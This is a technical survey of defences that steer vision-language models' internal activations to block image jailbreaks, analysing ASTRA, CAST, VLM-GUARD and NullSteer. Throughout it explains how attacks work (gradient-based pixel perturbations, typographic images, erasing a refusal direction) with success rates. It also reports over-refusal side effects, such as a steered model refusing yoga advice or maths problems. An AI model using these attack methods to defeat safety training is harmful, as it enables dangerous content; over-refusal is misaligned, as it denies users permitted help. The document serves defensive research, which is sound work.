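# Input-conditioned steering vectors as a defence against image jailbreaks

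## Image jailbreaks, activation steering and why fixed steering falls short

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests. An image jailbreak is an image, normally sent with a text prompt, that gets the model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Input-conditioned steering is a family of defences against such images. While the model generates its answer, these defences add or subtract a chosen direction in its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and the current input determines how strongly they do so, or whether they act at all. The aim is to stop jailbreaks without retraining the model, while barely changing how it responds to ordinary images.

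### How an image reaches the language model

Developers build most open VLMs from existing parts. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design. An image encoder, often a version of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), turns the picture into a list of vectors. The language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a vector. A small connecting network converts the image vectors into the same form. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the text tokens. In MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 32 visual tokens.

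The language model has typically already had its safety training, on text, and nothing in the design extends that training to the visual tokens. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the visual vectors as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the textual ones. The connecting network has learned that a picture of a bomb means *bomb*, but not that a request about it calls for a refusal. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same explanation, noting that the data used to join vision to language rarely contain safety examples.

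It is less clear how much the mere presence of an image weakens a model's safeguards. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) tested its defence on LLaVA-1.5, another open VLM. Without the defence, the model complied with 15% of 100 harmful written instructions when given text alone, and with 34% when a blank image was added. Liu and colleagues found no such effect with unrelated photographs. Paired with those, LLaVA-1.5 complied with about 5% of requests about illegal activity and 2% of requests for hate speech, and the rate rose only when the picture matched the request. The two groups used different prompts and judges, which may explain the discrepancy.

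The proposed causes also differ. *VLM-GUARD* attributes the jailbreaks to a "modality gap", a separation between image and text representations that blurs the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, attribute them to misplaced attention. In their account, when a user asks how to make the item in the image, LLaVA-1.5 gives too little weight to the region that shows whether the item is a chair or a bomb. This cannot be the full explanation, because a blank image has no dangerous region to overlook.

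### Two routes of attack

Perturbation attacks came first, in June 2023, when two groups published them within weeks of each other. A perturbation attack adds small pixel changes that an optimiser has chosen. The standard optimiser, projected gradient descent (PGD), needs the model's weights. It calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the model's output, moves all the pixels a little in the useful direction, pulls back any that have strayed past a set limit, and repeats. The limit is written ε:

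‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

No colour value in the attacked image x_adv may differ from its counterpart in the original x by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so papers give ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 16/255, each value can shift by about 6% of its range. A careful viewer may notice faint grain on a smooth patch of sky, but the image otherwise looks the same. At 64/255, about a quarter of the range, the noise is hard to miss. "Unconstrained" attacks drop this limit.

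Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, attacked MiniGPT-4 with full access to its weights and checked its answers to 40 harmful instructions by hand. With an ordinary image, the model complied with 26.2% of requests for attacks on social groups. An image perturbed at ε = 16/255 raised that to 61.5%, and an unconstrained one raised it to 78.5%. For violence and crime, the rate rose from 50.1% to 80.0% at the smallest perturbation budget, and larger budgets added little. The 50.1% baseline shows how weak the safety training of these early models was. The attackers optimised the image on 66 derogatory sentences, but it also weakened the model's refusals on subjects those sentences didn't cover.

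Attacks worked much better with access to the model's weights. On a version of LLaVA with stronger safety training, Qi and colleagues raised the share of outputs showing some toxic attribute from 9.2% to 52.3% by optimising images against that model. Images optimised against another model raised it only to about 18% or 21%.

Carlini and colleagues report success in every case they tried, but they counted only whether an image could force the model to begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. Their more lasting contribution was the comparison with text. The best text-only attacks of the day managed a similar task on Vicuna, the language model inside several of these VLMs, at most 8% of the time. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an optimiser can follow a gradient, which is harder with discrete words. An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. Qi and colleagues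 calculate that the image filling 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362507 possible settings, compared with at most 10^128 for 32 tokens of text.

Structured attacks followed in November 2023 and require neither access to the model's weights nor an optimiser. The image shows the harmful request openly, as legible text or a picture of the subject, while the accompanying prompt looks harmless. *FigStep* assumes an attacker who can only send one message and read the reply. Its attack had an average success rate of 82.5% across six open VLMs and 500 harmful questions.

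*MM-SafetyBench* turned the idea into a standard test with 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three images, making 5,040 pairs in total. One image is a generated picture of the subject, one shows its name in print, and one stacks the two together. The printed name accounts for most of the effect. On requests about illegal activity, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied 5.25% of the time with text alone, 22.68% with the generated picture and 79.38% with the printed name.

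The benchmark's overall average needs careful interpretation because five of the 13 scenarios, including legal, financial and health advice, had success rates between 79% and 95% without any image. That left few refusals for an image to overcome. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024), which introduced the steering defence ASTRA, leaves those five scenarios out of its tests.

The problem persists in newer models. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 state-of-the-art multimodal models and describes weaknesses arising from the interaction of text and images, which easily bypass safeguards built for one kind of input.

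### Steering vectors

As a model processes a token, it holds at each layer a vector of numbers for that token, typically a few thousand of them. This vector is the activation. A steering vector is a direction in the same space, which a defender (or an attacker) adds to the activations or subtracts from them during generation in order to change behaviour. The usual way to find one is a difference of means. Take a set of inputs A that show some property and a set B that lack it, record the activation h at one layer for each input, and subtract the averages:

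v = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

Whatever varies at random within both sets tends to average out, and what remains is the way in which the sets differ.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this recipe to 13 open, text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Set A held 128 harmful instructions, and set B held 128 harmless ones. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each of several token positions after the instruction, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal. Erasing that vector's direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to give three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

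The sign of a steering vector is easy to get wrong. Arditi and colleagues subtract activations for harmless requests from activations for harmful ones. Because their models recognise and refuse harmful requests, the result is a refusal direction, which a defender adds. A defender subtracts a harmful direction, which points towards jailbroken behaviour and has to come from a contrast between activations that lead to compliance and activations that do not.

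Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction, though *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the single-direction method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and reported that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful even as it complies. This suggests that defenders may be able to find a warning signal inside a model that has failed to refuse.

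### What a fixed push does to harmless inputs

The simplest defence takes a harmful direction v and subtracts it with the same strength every time:

h′ = h − α v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α is a number the defender picks in advance. This is fixed steering, and its weakness is that the subtracted term does not depend on h.

Suppose that jailbroken inputs score 10 on average along the direction v, and ordinary inputs score 2. The defender needs α = 8 to bring the jailbroken inputs down to the ordinary level. The same subtraction moves ordinary inputs from 2 to −6, a value the model's activations rarely reach without steering, and the two groups remain 8 apart. A smaller α shifts ordinary inputs less but leaves jailbroken inputs above the ordinary level of 2.

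The algebra shows only that fixed steering shifts harmless activations. How much the answers suffer depends on what the later layers do with that shift, which has to be measured by experiment. The yoga refusal is one example, but it came from adding a refusal direction, whereas the formula above subtracts a harmful one. Wang and colleagues tested fixed steering on two VLMs and found that it defended well against attack images but considerably reduced performance on ordinary visual questions. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered text models this way and found that refusals rose for harmful and harmless prompts alike.

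The remedy, in general terms, is to let the input set the strength:

h′ = h − α g(x) v/‖v‖

The new factor g(x) should be close to zero for an ordinary input x and large for a jailbreak. It can be binary or take intermediate values. The part of the defence that computes g(x) is called the gate. Fixed steering needs only a good direction, but input-conditioned steering must also distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary inputs, and it can be no more selective than its gate.

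Lee and colleagues built the best-known precursor, for text models only. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal direction and a condition vector, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful ones. CAST measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector and adds the refusal direction only if this similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not used to build this check, CAST raised Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with very little safety training, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

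Those good results came from harmless prompts similar to the ones used to set the gate, and CAST did worse on less similar prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that models under CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, because the gate misclassified the problems as harmful requests and the models refused to solve them. One likely reason is that in some models the gate opens when similarity to the condition vector is *low*, and much unfamiliar but harmless text has low similarity to almost any vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which presents another rival method, finds that the gate also often fails to open when the task is to reduce toxic output, and argues for graded steering strength instead of an on-off switch.

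In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. They took prompts that had jailbroken four text models and wrote ten harmless variants of each, half with the same sentence structure and half reusing the alarming words. They then tested fixed steering and three input-conditioned methods, including CAST. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, could stay nearly unchanged while the steered models refused many of the harmless variants. A general benchmark can therefore miss a defence's side effects on prompts that resemble the attacks it was built to stop.

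Papers in this field often call defences that vary with the input "adaptive", as Wang and colleagues do in their subtitle. Security research has an older use of the word, in which an attacker who knows the defence optimises an adaptive attack against the defended model. A defence that varies with the input may or may not withstand such an attack. Here "adaptive" refers only to attacks. An unseen attack is of a kind that was not used to build the defence. It is a weaker test than an adaptive attack because the attacker is not targeting the defence.

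### How researchers keep score

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts for which a judge finds that the model complied. Qi and colleagues judge the answers by reading them, *VLM-GUARD* uses the safety classifier Llama Guard, and Wang and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Because the judges differ, an ASR of 10% in one paper is not equivalent to 10% in another, and comparisons are safest within a single paper.

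Many researchers measure toxic language with Detoxify, a classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 on toxicity and related attributes, but they report the results differently. Qi and colleagues report the share of outputs that score above 0.5, while Wang and colleagues report the average toxicity score as a percentage.

Low scores on both measures are worthless if the model has stopped being useful, or has started to produce gibberish. To catch gibberish, papers report perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text; fluent writing scores low. Three benchmarks cover ordinary use:

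- MM-Vet asks open-ended questions about images, covering six abilities such as recognition, reading text and spatial awareness. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1.
- MMBench covers twenty abilities with multiple-choice questions, and the score is plain accuracy.
- XSTest contains 250 safe written prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution. The score is the share that the model agrees to answer.

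Of the three, only XSTest tests for over-refusal, and it uses text prompts. None of them consists of harmless images that closely resemble an attack, which would be the visual equivalent of the text neighbours that Canesse and colleagues wrote. A VLM defence can therefore score well on all three without being tested for over-refusal on such images.

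## How ASTRA builds a harmful direction from adversarial images and applies it

ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, uses a single harmful direction v both to detect an attack and to correct for it. The defence subtracts v from the current activation, with a strength set by the angle between the two. CAST, the text-only precursor, uses a separate vector for each job. With one shared vector, the defender doesn't need a separate detector, but an error in v damages both detection and correction.

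The defender finds v once, before deployment, by attacking the model and identifying which parts of the attack images cause the jailbreak. After deployment, the defence adds one short calculation for each token the model generates.

### Locating the attack inside the image

Wang and colleagues used PGD to turn ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into 16 adversarial images for each combination of attack type and perturbation budget. The budgets were ε = 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and unlimited. The two attack types were "Jailbreak" images, which make the model comply with harmful instructions, and "Toxicity" images, which make it write abusive text. Each combination has its own steering vector v, so the attacks in the main tests are of the same type and budget as the ones that produced the vector.

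An attacked photograph of a lizard still looks like a lizard, and much of what the model computes from it concerns the lizard. To isolate the part that concerns the jailbreak, Wang and colleagues mask random selections of the visual tokens and measure how likely the model still is to comply. For each selection they record

f(g) = log P(r | image masked by g, harmful instruction)

The list g has a one or a zero for each visual token, and a zero marks a masked token. The text r is a compliant opening that starts with "Sure", and P is the probability that the model produces it. A single forward pass (one run of the network over a given text) gives this probability, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. If f drops sharply, the masked tokens were probably helping the attack.

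Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of 96 random maskings per image, each round with a different harmful instruction. For 16 images this comes to 4,608 forward passes, which is very little computation compared with retraining a model. Making the images takes more computation, because PGD ran for 2,500 steps on each image, or 40,000 in total, and every step also needs a backward pass to compute gradients.

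Each masking hides many tokens at once, so the defender still has to divide the effect among them. ASTRA fits a linear model that predicts f(g) by adding up a weight w_j for every token j that remains visible. It chooses the weights by Lasso regression, which minimises

Σ_n ( f(g_n) − b − Σ_j w_j g_nj )² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The left-hand sum is the prediction error over the 96 maskings, with b as a baseline. The right-hand sum penalises large weights, and a big enough λ drives most of them to exactly zero. A large positive weight means the token's presence makes the compliant opening more likely.

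The technique comes from work on explaining text models. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used it to find which sentences of a document had led a language model to make a particular statement. Usually only a handful of sentences mattered, so Lasso needed few measurements. In one example, 32 maskings were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 passes.

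ASTRA relies more heavily on the assumption that few parts matter. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. That gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, and 96 maskings cannot determine 576 weights unless most of the weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that this holds for sentences. It is less obvious for perturbed images, because PGD can alter every pixel and may spread its effect over the whole picture. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 visual tokens, so 96 maskings are ample without the assumption.

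### From masked tokens to a direction

The defender now masks the 15 tokens with the highest weights and compares the model's activations with and without them:

v = mean over the 16 images of [ a(image) − a(image with top 15 tokens masked) ]

Here a(·) is the activation at the prompt's last token, at one chosen layer. In this kind of language model, a token's activation can't draw on later tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire image and prompt. The model also uses it to predict the first word of its answer. Because v is the attacked image's activation minus the masked version's, it points towards the attack, which makes it a harmful direction.

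The prompt for this step contains the image and the fixed markers that surround a user's message, but the query itself is empty. Wang and colleagues left it empty because they wanted a direction that did not depend on the wording of any query and would carry over to a wider range of jailbreaks. If they had kept the harmful instructions from the masking stage, the same instruction would have appeared on both sides of the subtraction, and its own contribution would have largely cancelled. However, the effect of its interaction with the image would have remained, so a vector built from requests about computer viruses might have partly encoded the topic of computer viruses.

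The empty query also has a drawback. With no request to comply with or refuse, v captures only how the adversarial tokens alter the model's state beforehand. This is useful only if the same alteration also drives compliance once a harmful request arrives. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that it does. By adding or subtracting v with fixed strength at suitable middle or final layers of MiniGPT-4, they could shift the meaning of its outputs in either direction.

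The token-level mask leaves 561 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens the same on both sides of each subtraction, so most of the photograph cancels before any averaging. It would be simpler to subtract the activation for a blank image from the activation for the whole adversarial image, but each difference would then include whatever the photograph shows as well as the attack. Averaging over 16 images shrinks such random content only by a factor of about four, the square root of 16, and doesn't shrink anything that all photographs share, such as not being blank. On Qwen2-VL, the third model in the study, whole-image vectors gave a weaker defence than token-level ones at every perturbation budget.

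The argument is less convincing for MiniGPT-4, where 15 tokens make up nearly half of the image. Its tokens also do not correspond to patches. A module called a Q-Former produces them by extracting features from the whole picture, so a single token may mix traces of the attack with ordinary content. Wang and colleagues nonetheless set the number at 15 for all three models. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the masked-token difference as part of a different update rule.

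### The update rule

During generation, ASTRA replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − α · max( cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0 ) · v/‖v‖

The last factor, v/‖v‖, has length 1, so only the direction of v matters. The cosine measures how closely the activation, minus the calibration activation h₀, lines up with v. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (aligned).

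Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero ensures that the defence changes only activations that have a positive cosine with v. Without this limit, a negative cosine would turn the subtraction into an addition, and the defence would push harmless activations towards the harmful direction.

The factor ‖h‖ scales the push to the length of the activation, which can differ greatly between models and layers. A push of 10 units might barely change a long activation but overwhelm a short one. The length of the push is α times the cosine times ‖h‖, so α has no units and a defender can compare it across models.

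Wang and colleagues chose α on validation data to balance defence with performance on ordinary questions. For MiniGPT-4, they used 5 against Toxicity attacks and 7 against Jailbreak attacks. For Qwen2-VL, they used 7 in every case. For LLaVA-1.5, they used 10, except against unconstrained Toxicity attacks, where they used 15.

The defence acts at one layer halfway through the language model, which is layer 20 of 40 in the two 13-billion-parameter models and layer 14 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues compared layers using fixed steering instead of the full rule, so they didn't have to retune α for each layer.

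ASTRA steers only the tokens that the model generates, not the prompt or the image in it. It recomputes the gate at each new token, so the strength of the steering can change during an answer. Taken literally, steering only generated tokens leaves the first token of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts it from the last token of the prompt. ASTRA also measures v at the end of a prompt but subtracts it from activations in the middle of an answer, which assumes that the same direction is harmful in both places.

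Because ASTRA steers at a single layer, the push at one token alters only the layers above. Later tokens still pass through the lower layers as they would in the undefended model, so earlier pushes affect the cosine at the next token only through the words the model has already written. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* can steer at several layers, and there a push at a lower layer changes the activations that the higher gates depend on.

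### Why the angle needs a centre

The cosine can separate attacks from ordinary inputs only if their activations point in noticeably different directions. Measured from the origin, they often don't. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes the activations of modern language models as a large vector μ, shared by all tokens at a layer, plus smaller variation around it:

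h = μ + variation

For this reason, two randomly chosen activations from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5, far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the cosines in real models would be very unlikely if the vectors were drawn evenly from all directions.

A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Let v point along the first axis, and let ordinary activations cluster around h₀ = (60, 80), which is 100 units from the origin. An ordinary input produces the activation (57, 84) and an adversarial input produces (64, 83). With α = 7, the rule gives:

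| | Ordinary input | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (57, 84) | (64, 83) |
| Angle to v, measured from the origin | 55.8° | 52.4° |
| Cosine without h₀ | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Length of the push without h₀ | 399 | 448 |
| Calibrated activation h − h₀ | (−3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Angle to v, measured from h₀ | 126.9° | 36.9° |
| Cosine with h₀ | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| Length of the push with h₀ | 0 | 587 |

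Measured from the origin, the two activations lie within four degrees of each other, so the defence would push both almost equally hard, much as fixed steering would. The same activations are 90 degrees apart when measured from h₀, and the defence does not push the ordinary input at all.

The example exaggerates the offset by making the shared vector twenty times as long as the typical variation around it. If two random activations have a cosine of about 0.5, the two lengths are roughly equal. Raw angles would then reduce the apparent difference between the two inputs but not remove it.

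To obtain h₀, Wang and colleagues gave the model 21 ImageNet images, each with the question "What is the image about?", and averaged the activations of the tokens in its answers. (They give the figure of 21 in the supplement, but describe it in the main text as a large number of queries.) They used generated tokens because those are the ones ASTRA steers. The vector v does not need to be corrected with h₀ because it is a difference between two activations, so the part they share cancels.

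Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had already used mean subtraction to steer text models. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, they subtracted the average activation over general text to build better steering vectors, whereas ASTRA uses the subtraction to correct its gate. They found a substantial offset in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two older open models, but a much smaller one in Llama-2. LLaVA-1.5's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so calibration may matter less there than in Qwen2-VL, the model on which Wang and colleagues measured its benefit.

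The uncalibrated rule that Wang and colleagues print also lacks the factor ‖h‖. If they used the two formulas as printed, the two versions differed in the length of the push as well as the centre, so some of the measured improvement may come from the length.

### A ramp that starts at zero

Unlike CAST, ASTRA has no threshold to set. Its push begins as soon as the calibrated cosine rises above zero and grows in proportion to it:

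length of push = α · cos · ‖h‖, for any cosine above 0

ASTRA changes borderline inputs less than CAST does, because its steering grows with the calibrated cosine. An input just on the wrong side of CAST's threshold receives the entire refusal direction, whereas ASTRA shifts the activation of an input with a calibrated cosine of 0.01 by 7% of the activation's length (at α = 7). But CAST's threshold can sit well above the level of ordinary inputs, so that small increases don't trigger steering, while ASTRA steers any input whose calibrated cosine is above zero.

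*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* also uses a graded gate. A small classifier, trained on both unwanted and harmless text, gives each token a value between 0 and 1, and the method blends the original activation with the steered one in that proportion. The change therefore never exceeds the full strength of the underlying steering method. The harmless examples also help set the classifier's boundary, whereas in ASTRA harmless examples affect the gate only through h₀, and the boundary is always perpendicular to v.

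### Why the push overshoots

At the values of α that Wang and colleagues chose, ASTRA does much more than remove the harmful component from the activation, which is how they describe it.

In the simplest case, with no offset (h₀ = 0), the component of h along v is cos · ‖h‖. Setting α = 1 subtracts exactly this amount, which leaves the activation with no component in the harmful direction. Setting α = 7 turns a component of 1 into −6, reversing it and making it six times as large.

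An offset increases the overshoot, because the rule takes the cosine from the calibrated activation but the length from the uncalibrated one. The component that distinguishes an input from the average is cos · ‖h − h₀‖, and the push exceeds it by a factor of

α · ‖h‖ / ‖h − h₀‖

In the worked example, this factor is about 147. The adversarial activation lay 4 units from the centre in the harmful direction, and the defence moved it 587 units in the opposite direction, to (−523, 83). A typical cosine of 0.5 implies a smaller offset, which would make the factor about 10.

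The push is as long as the activation when the cosine equals 1/α, which is 0.20 for α = 5, 0.14 for α = 7, 0.10 for α = 10 and 0.067 for α = 15. When Wang and colleagues tested fixed steering at different layers, a push 0.8 times as long as the activation was enough to change the meaning of the output. With α = 7, ASTRA's push reaches that relative length at a cosine of 0.11.

There is a reasonable case for such large values of α, since they produce a strong correction even when an activation's cosine with v is small. Cosines in high-dimensional spaces tend to be small, and those of successful attacks may be too. If adversarial inputs had calibrated cosines of around 0.15, removing the component along v would change the activation by only 15% of its length, which might be too little to prevent the jailbreak.

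The correction may also displace other information. The later layers of these models rescale each activation to a standard length before processing it, so their output depends mainly on its direction. When the correction is several times as long as h, the resulting activation points mostly opposite to v, and whatever else h encoded, such as the topic of the question, makes up a smaller share of what the later layers receive.

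ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction but does not add a refusal direction, so its rule does not require the model to refuse. Some of the sample answers in the supplement are harmless without being clear refusals. When a user asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, the defended LLaVA-1.5 described a lizard on a tree branch. The defended MiniGPT-4, asked to write a computer virus, replied that the image was not showing up and that it did not understand the question. Qwen2-VL gave an ordinary refusal, the only one of these three answers to identify the request as the problem.

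### Ordinary inputs with small positive cosines

ASTRA also steers some harmless tokens, and the same steep ramp applies to them. Because h₀ is the average of the calibration tokens, their components along v, measured from h₀, average exactly zero. Unless all these components are zero, some are positive, and ASTRA pushes those tokens even though they come from plain descriptions of ordinary photographs.

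How strongly ASTRA steers harmless inputs depends on how their cosines with the harmful direction are distributed. If calibrated activations were spread evenly in all directions, about half of ordinary tokens would have a positive cosine, typically about one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For Qwen2-VL, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, that is about 0.017. At α = 7, steering would then change an activation by about 12% of its length, which the model might well tolerate.

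Jorgensen and colleagues cite evidence that activations form distinct clusters as well as sharing an offset, and subtracting a single average cannot centre several clusters at once. The calibration set is also narrow, consisting of 21 photographs and one question. A page of algebra or a screenshot of computer code calls for a different kind of answer, so the activations may differ from h₀ for reasons unrelated to safety. If that difference points even slightly towards v, ASTRA will steer nearly every token of the answer.

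Suppose such an input in the worked example produces the activation (61, 87). It lies only 1 unit from the centre in the harmful direction, compared with 4 for the attack, and 7 units away in a harmless direction. Its calibrated cosine is 0.14. At α = 7, the defence moves it 105 units, about the length of the activation, to (−44, 87). It is hard to say that a shift of this size leaves the input nearly alone, though whether the answer suffers depends on how the later layers respond.

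This problem seems rare on the standard benchmarks, since ASTRA changed the scores for ordinary questions by about two points at most. Either the cosines are mostly negative or tiny, or the steering does little damage to the models' answers. Wang and colleagues also tuned α on validation questions from two of those benchmarks, MM-Vet and MMBench, so the good scores are weaker evidence about how ASTRA affects other kinds of harmless input.

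A defender could avoid steering harmless inputs with weak positive cosines by replacing max(cos, 0) with max(cos − τ, 0), where τ is set just above the cosines of a broad sample of harmless inputs. Attacks with cosines below τ would also go unsteered, and the more the cosines of attacks and harmless inputs overlap, the more attacks this would miss.

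## Subspace projection and the limits of its guarantees

ASTRA leaves an activation unchanged only if the activation's calibrated cosine is zero or negative, and nobody can tell in advance which harmless inputs will meet that condition. Three later defences use projection, a linear algebra operation that removes chosen directions from a vector and keeps the rest. Projection is attractive because a defender can prove some things about it before running a model. But a proof covers only the vectors named in its assumptions, and a VLM in use keeps producing new vectors.

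For a single direction u of length 1, projection is

h′ = h − (u · h) u

If u points along the first axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). ASTRA's rule does the same to a positive component when α = 1 and there is no offset, but projection deletes negative components as well. To delete several directions at once, a defender puts them in the columns of a matrix U and computes

h′ = (I − UUᵀ) h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and UUᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace. The formula is a projection only if the columns of U are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

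VLM-GUARD deletes a subspace learned from text. NullSteer (Zhu et al., CVPR 2026) protects a subspace learned from harmless inputs and makes corrections only outside it. CARE, from *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou et al., 2026), deletes subspaces learned from attacks. The paper calls what remains the "safety subspace", but in VLM-GUARD a similar term refers to the deleted part, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which directions are dangerous.

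| | VLM-GUARD | NullSteer | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Text, using the language model inside the VLM | Adversarial images and harmless image–text pairs | Several kinds of attack image with their prompts, and ordinary photographs |
| Change to the activation | Deletes one subspace | Adds a learned correction | Deletes an image subspace and a text subspace, then blends the results |
| Gate | Binary | No separate gate, but the correction depends on the part of the activation outside the protected subspace | None |

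### A subspace learned from text

VLM-GUARD treats the language model inside the VLM as the more reliable guide to safety, because its safety training took place before the image encoder was attached. The method collects differences between activations in the text model and finds an r-dimensional subspace that they span. VLM-GUARD calls this subspace the safety steering direction, although r can exceed one. At a given layer, the method subtracts the part of the VLM's activation that lies in the subspace. The stated purpose is to minimise the image's influence on the model's representations.

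Subspace projection may not make a model safer. Arditi and colleagues erased a direction that separated harmful from harmless text, and their models largely stopped refusing. If a defender deletes a similar direction from a VLM, the deleted part may contain confusion introduced by the image, but it may also contain the model's own signal that a request is harmful. The calculation is the same in both cases, so only tests can show which effect is larger.

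The gate is binary, so an input receives either the whole projection or none of it. VLM-GUARD justifies the gate with the view that even models without safety training can often detect harmful intent. When the gate classifies an input as harmless, the activation is guaranteed to stay unchanged. This guarantee covers only the harmless inputs that the gate classifies correctly.

Learning the subspace from text means the defender needs no adversarial images and does not fit the subspace to any one attack. But PGD can move an activation in any direction that changes to the image can produce, and the construction does not guarantee that this shift falls inside a subspace spanned by differences between texts.

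### A map that leaves the benign sample alone

NullSteer starts instead with the activations that the defence should not change. Zhu and colleagues take this idea from work on editing facts in language models and from *AlphaSteer*, the text-only alternative to CAST. Both use the null space of a set of vectors, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them.

The defender records N_b activations from harmless image–text pairs and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. A matrix P then projects any activation onto the null space of that sample. During generation the defence applies

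h′ = h + λ Δ̃ P h

at the same layers that ASTRA uses. The matrix Δ̃ comes from a fit to malicious examples, and λ sets the strength.

The guarantee concerns the span of the benign sample, which contains every vector that one can build by adding up multiples of the sampled activations. Any such vector has the form h = H_b c, where c is a list of multipliers. Since P is perpendicular to every column of H_b:

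1. P h = P H_b c = 0.
2. Therefore h′ = h + λ Δ̃ · 0 = h.

The proof is sound and holds for any Δ̃ and any λ. It follows that if every activation the defence is applied to lies in the span, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without the defence, so the model's output probabilities are unchanged.

NullSteer doesn't need ASTRA's calibration activation either. The average of the sampled activations lies in their span, so the method already protects most of the large component that all activations share.

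A three-dimensional example shows the map at work. Suppose the benign sample consists of (4, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0). Their span is the plane in which the third number is zero, and P keeps only that third number. The defender also has one malicious activation, (4, 1, 2), and wants the defence to add (4, −2, 0) to it. Without any penalty on large corrections, the smallest map that does this adds h₃/2 times (4, −2, 0), where h₃ is the activation's third number. With λ = 1 the result is:

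| Input | Activation | Part outside the span | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled benign input | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | None |
| New benign input inside the span | (5, 1, 0) | 0 | None |
| New benign input just outside it | (4, 1, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.4, −0.2, 0) |
| Malicious training input | (4, 1, 2) | 2 | (4, −2, 0) |
| New attack inside the span | (1, 9, 0) | 0 | None |

### Where the guarantee stops

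The last row shows the most serious limit. A span is much larger than the region where benign activations occur, because the multipliers in c can be huge or negative. The activation (1, 9, 0) is nothing like either benign example, but it is a combination of them, so the defence does nothing. The proof that the defence leaves harmless inputs unchanged applies equally to an attack whose activation stays in the span, and raising λ makes no difference.

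The near miss in the third row matters more in everyday use. A new harmless activation splits into a part inside the span and a remainder, and NullSteer multiplies the remainder by λΔ̃. A small remainder gets a small correction, but the correction's size also depends on Δ̃, which the guarantee doesn't constrain. Zhu and colleagues state that the update vanishes for benign multimodal prompts in general, but the theorem establishes this only for activations in the span of the sample. *AlphaSteer* more carefully describes the vector for benign data as "nearly zero".

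The sample may also not represent all token positions. The formulas take one activation from each benign pair, but the update applies to every activation at the chosen layer. If the sampled activations all come from one position, such as the end of the prompt, an activation from the middle of an answer may lie outside their span even when the prompt was in the sample.

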